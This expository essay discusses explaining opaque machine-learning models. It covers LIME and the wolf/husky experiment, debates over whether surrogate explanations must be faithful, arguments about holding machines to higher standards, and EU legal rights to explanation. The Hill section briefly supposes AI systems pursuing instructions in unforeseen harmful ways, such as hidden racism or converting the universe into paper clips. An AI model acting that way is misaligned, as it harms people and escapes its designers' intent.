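A local surrogate model is a simple model that approximates a complicated one for inputs close to a particular case. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known method for making one, LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations".

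1. The program divides the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. It makes many altered copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. It runs the original model on every copy and records the score.
4. It fits a weighted sum that predicts the score from which patches are visible, using only a few patches and giving more importance to copies that are close to the original.
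5. It highlights the patches with the largest weights.

In symbols, the fourth step chooses the weights that minimise

sum of nearness × (model's score − surrogate's score)²

over all the altered copies. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ in picture A lie in different patches, that grey means a value of 0.5, and that the patches with x₄ and x₅ stay visible. There are then four versions of the picture. If all four count equally, the best surrogate is 0.14 + 0.89p − 0.25q, where p and q are 1 if the patches with x₁ and x₂ are visible, and 0 if they are grey.

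| Patch with x₁ | Patch with x₂ | f | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| visible | visible | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| grey | visible | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| visible | grey | 1.15 | 1.03 |
| grey | grey | 0.02 | 0.14 |

The network answers "dog" when f is above 1, so the surrogate gives the right answer all four times. The surrogate indicates that the first patch counts in favour of "dog" and the second against. But the second conclusion depends on the choice of grey. If the program had painted the second patch white instead, x₂ would have risen to 1 and f would have fallen to 0.14, so that patch would have seemed to count in favour. Covering part of a picture removes information, but the network also responds to whatever covers it.

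Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on a classifier they had deliberately trained badly. They trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's appearance. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. The classifier had mislabeled two of the ten, a husky in snow and a wolf without snow.

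| | Before seeing LIME's explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Zerilli calls this a very pure case of explanation by beliefs, since the classifier in effect believed that snow indicates a wolf. He describes the classifier as a deep learning model, but the part that learned to separate wolves from huskies was logistic regression, which uses a simple weighted sum. Its inputs came from an early layer of an existing image network. The factor it relied on, snow, also has a common name and is visible in a single part of the picture. The experiment is good evidence that LIME can reveal such a factor, but it provides little evidence about features like f.

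Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that LIME has some limits of this kind. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no selection of patches can explain the label, because the tint covers the whole image. Race in X-rays may present the same difficulty, since Gichoya and colleagues found that one ninth of an image was often almost as informative as the whole. Greying out any one patch would then hardly change the model's answer, and LIME might not identify any patch as important.

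### Whether an explanation has to be faithful

Rudin argues that explanations drawn from a surrogate model can't be completely faithful to the original model. If the surrogate matched the original perfectly, people could use it and discard the original. If it agrees with the original in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong in the rest, and a person given an explanation can't tell whether theirs is one of the wrong ones.

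A surrogate can also match a model's answers while using different features. Rudin describes a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, using age and criminal history but not race. Because race is correlated with both in the data, a surrogate might predict the model's answers fairly well with a rule that uses race. The explanation "This model predicts you will be arrested because you are black" would then be false.

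Günther and Kasirzadeh use Rudin's charge against approximate explanations of proper black boxes. They add that nobody could check such an explanation, because that would require comparing it with the content of f, which nobody knows.

Zerilli replies that an explanation can be good enough without being faithful. He thinks an explanation often suffices if it is short, has roughly the form of beliefs and desires, and predicts the system's answers about as well as people's reasons predict their decisions. When a council bans tall buildings, residents want to know the two or three considerations that persuaded most members, and scans of the members' brains would not help. He admits that the explanation citing race would be somewhat misleading, but thinks it would still be valuable if it predicted the risk scores accurately.

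The value of an explanation of a model's scores depends on who is using it. A researcher investigating discrimination learns something important from an explanation that high scores correlate with race. But a prisoner whose file wrongly lists an extra conviction needs to know that the model uses criminal history, and the explanation about race would lead the prisoner to challenge the wrong thing. The prisoner needs to know what would happen if the record were different, so an explanation that only predicts scores well in existing cases isn't enough.

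People can test an explanation without knowing what any hidden feature represents. They can compare prisoners who have the same age and criminal history but differ in race. If the model gives these prisoners the same score, it doesn't use race, however well race predicts its answers overall. People can also change one entry in a prisoner's file and see whether the score changes as the explanation implies. In a neural network, they can alter hidden units. Bau and colleagues, for example, removed the units that detected snow from a network that recognised ski resorts.

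Unfaithful explanations can therefore be detected without access to a feature's content, contrary to what Günther and Kasirzadeh claim. Tests like these can show whether a model depends on something we can name, but they can't show that a short description captures everything f responds to. A careless test can also mislead, as the choice between grey and white patches shows. Still, Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong is too strong. An explanation can be true even if it leaves things out, as when a bank says that an applicant's debts counted against them but doesn't mention the exponent.

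Ribeiro and colleagues tested their method, LIME, on two kinds of text classifier and found that it identified more than 90 per cent of the features that mattered. This test requires researchers to know already which features matter, so it can't be repeated on a model that nobody understands. In another experiment, LIME helped people choose the better of two text classifiers. The first was right for 94.0 per cent of the original test documents and the second for 88.6 per cent, but on new websites the first scored 57.3 per cent and the second 69.0 per cent. LIME had shown that the first relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the documents' headers and had nothing to do with their subject. As in the case of the wolves, this is useful evidence about a model's dependence on recognisable inputs.

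Zerilli concedes that methods like LIME do badly when many features contribute about equally. A short list of features then predicts poorly, and a complete one is too long to understand. Patterns spread over hundreds of pixels have this problem, so his defence is weakest for the models most likely to be proper black boxes.

### Later arguments about the double standard

Other philosophers have since argued that machines should meet a higher standard even if their inner workings are no harder to follow than people's. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants for the sake of argument that networks and people are equally transparent, but objects that they are opaque in different ways. Human thought evolved slowly and works similarly in everyone, so we know roughly what to expect from it. Networks change quickly, learn from very different data and may pursue their instructions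 in ways no person would. Hill's examples range from new and better-hidden forms of racism to an AI that turns the universe into paper clips. On this view, the higher standard isn't a double standard, because it should apply to any decision-maker with such unpredictable inner workings, including a new kind of human.

The dog classifier gives Hill's argument some support. When the pixel x₂ failed in the earlier example, the network classified almost every picture as a dog, a mistake that no tired or prejudiced person would make. But a fixed network is more stable than a person in one respect, since it normally gives the same answer to the same picture. Hill's comparison is more convincing as a claim about kinds of decision-makers than about a single network that engineers have tested for years. It also supports a demand for evidence of safety, which need not come from transparency.

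Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, argues that giving a reason can change how people act afterward. A manager who rejects an applicant for lack of experience is committed to that reason, and colleagues will object if the manager hires someone equally inexperienced the next day. Even if the manager made the reason up, they may start to act on it, which makes it a better guide to their later decisions. A separate program that explains a network's answers has no such effect on the network, so if it cites age when the network uses ethnicity, it will keep being wrong until somebody notices.

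Peters draws on experiments in which people failed to notice that researchers had switched their choices. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces, received the other photograph, and explained why they had chosen it. Critics of human transparency often cite this as proof that people make up their reasons. But in follow-up studies, participants tended to choose the face they had defended over the one they had originally picked. In a similar experiment on political opinions, the changed attitudes lasted at least a week, especially among people who had given reasons for them.

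These results show that giving reasons can change later behaviour, but not that people's reasons predict their decisions better than a surrogate model predicts a network's outputs. Peters knew of no study that had compared the two. Peters also warns that explanations that give reasons may mislead people into trusting a machine as they would someone who had made a commitment.

An organisation can make the commitment instead. If a bank publishes a rule that it won't refuse anyone because of their postcode, it can test whether its model follows the rule and correct the model if not. A regulator can hold the bank to account if it fails to do so. This doesn't give the model a reason, but applicants can rely on the rule much as they rely on the manager's.

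### What a design-level account can contain

For a network that decides by features like f, such a commitment would be one part of a larger account. Engineers could also describe the following without interpreting any hidden feature:

- the task, and who chose it
- the training pictures, where they came from and who labelled them
- the inputs, including relevant facts that the model never receives
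- error rates on new pictures, both overall and for different kinds of picture
- known failures, such as answering "dog" when x₂ is nearly black
- the conditions under which a person should check the answer

The error rates can help someone contest a decision. Suppose a website for pet owners deletes photographs in which the dog classifier finds no dog. In the earlier example, the classifier made 40 errors in 100 pictures of dogs with hidden ears, and 10 in the other 900. An owner whose dog had its ears under a hat would have strong grounds to ask for a human check. Neither the owner nor the person who checked the picture and restored it would need to know what f represents.

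Error rates alone aren't enough. If Ribeiro and colleagues had tested their wolf classifier only on wolves in snow and huskies without snow, it would have looked excellent. A description of the training pictures would have revealed the problem. Knowing where the data came from can matter even when a model's reasons are clear. Zerilli mentions hospital data in which patients with asthma recovered from pneumonia unusually well, probably because doctors treated them more aggressively. "This patient has asthma, so the risk is low" is an intelligible reason, but a doctor who didn't know about the extra treatment might send the patient home because of it.

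People can also challenge the facts that a model used in a decision about them. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again, needs more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin points out that if only 1 per cent of the entries contain a typing error, more than half of all files will have at least one. With 130 independent entries, the figure is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 per cent. Rudin adds that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current offence, and that many judges may not know this. A defendant who knew it could ask the judge to consider the offence separately.

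However, a design-level account doesn't let anyone challenge how the model weighed the facts in a particular case. If the data were correct, the case was ordinary and the model usually performs well, a refused applicant can only ask a person to decide again. That person will have to give their own reasons, because the model's answer comes with none.

Rudin would avoid the problem by using models that people can understand from the start. She reports that a model with three rules, based on age and number of past crimes, predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, and that she has never found a high-stakes application that required a complete black box. Her argument is strong when the inputs are facts such as age and income, but weaker for images, where she acknowledges that deep learning performs much better. Even there, she thinks engineers can build some interpretability into the models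 without losing accuracy.

### What the law requires

In the United States, lenders must provide "statements of reasons" when they refuse a loan, as Binns and colleagues note. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) instead entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. It also generally gives them the right to have a person intervene, to express their point of view and to contest the decision.

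In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and claimed that further details were a trade secret. An Austrian court found this explanation insufficient. The court responsible for enforcing that decision appointed an expert, who thought Dun & Bradstreet should disclose the woman's data, the mathematical formula, and the value she had received for each factor. The expert also thought it should provide other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that the woman could check the calculation.

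The second court asked the Court of Justice what the law required. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that people can understand which of their data it used and how. Sending them an algorithm isn't a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. It may be appropriate to tell them how far different data would have led to a different result. If a company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

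The ruling doesn't require explanations to cite beliefs, so a proper black box can still have a lawful explanation. A bank that used f for loans couldn't satisfy the Court by sending applicants the formula, but it might do so by telling them how a change in their income or debts would have affected the answer. The words "actually applied" also suggest that if a model used criminal history, an explanation citing race would be inadequate even if it predicted the model's answers well. A company that scored video interviews by features like f would have more difficulty. It could say that it used the video, but might be unable to explain intelligibly how.

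Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people seriously affected by decisions that organisations make using high-risk AI systems. The organisation must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, even when a person made the decision with the system's help. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

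It is uncertain how far people can already use Article 86. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments now in force postponed the obligations for such high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, which covers the original proposal, describes the delay as applying to Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it may have taken effect on the original date. But it covers only high-risk systems, which Chapter III defines, so a company could argue that the right has no practical effect until that chapter applies. For now, someone refused credit by a machine has a clearer claim under the GDPR.
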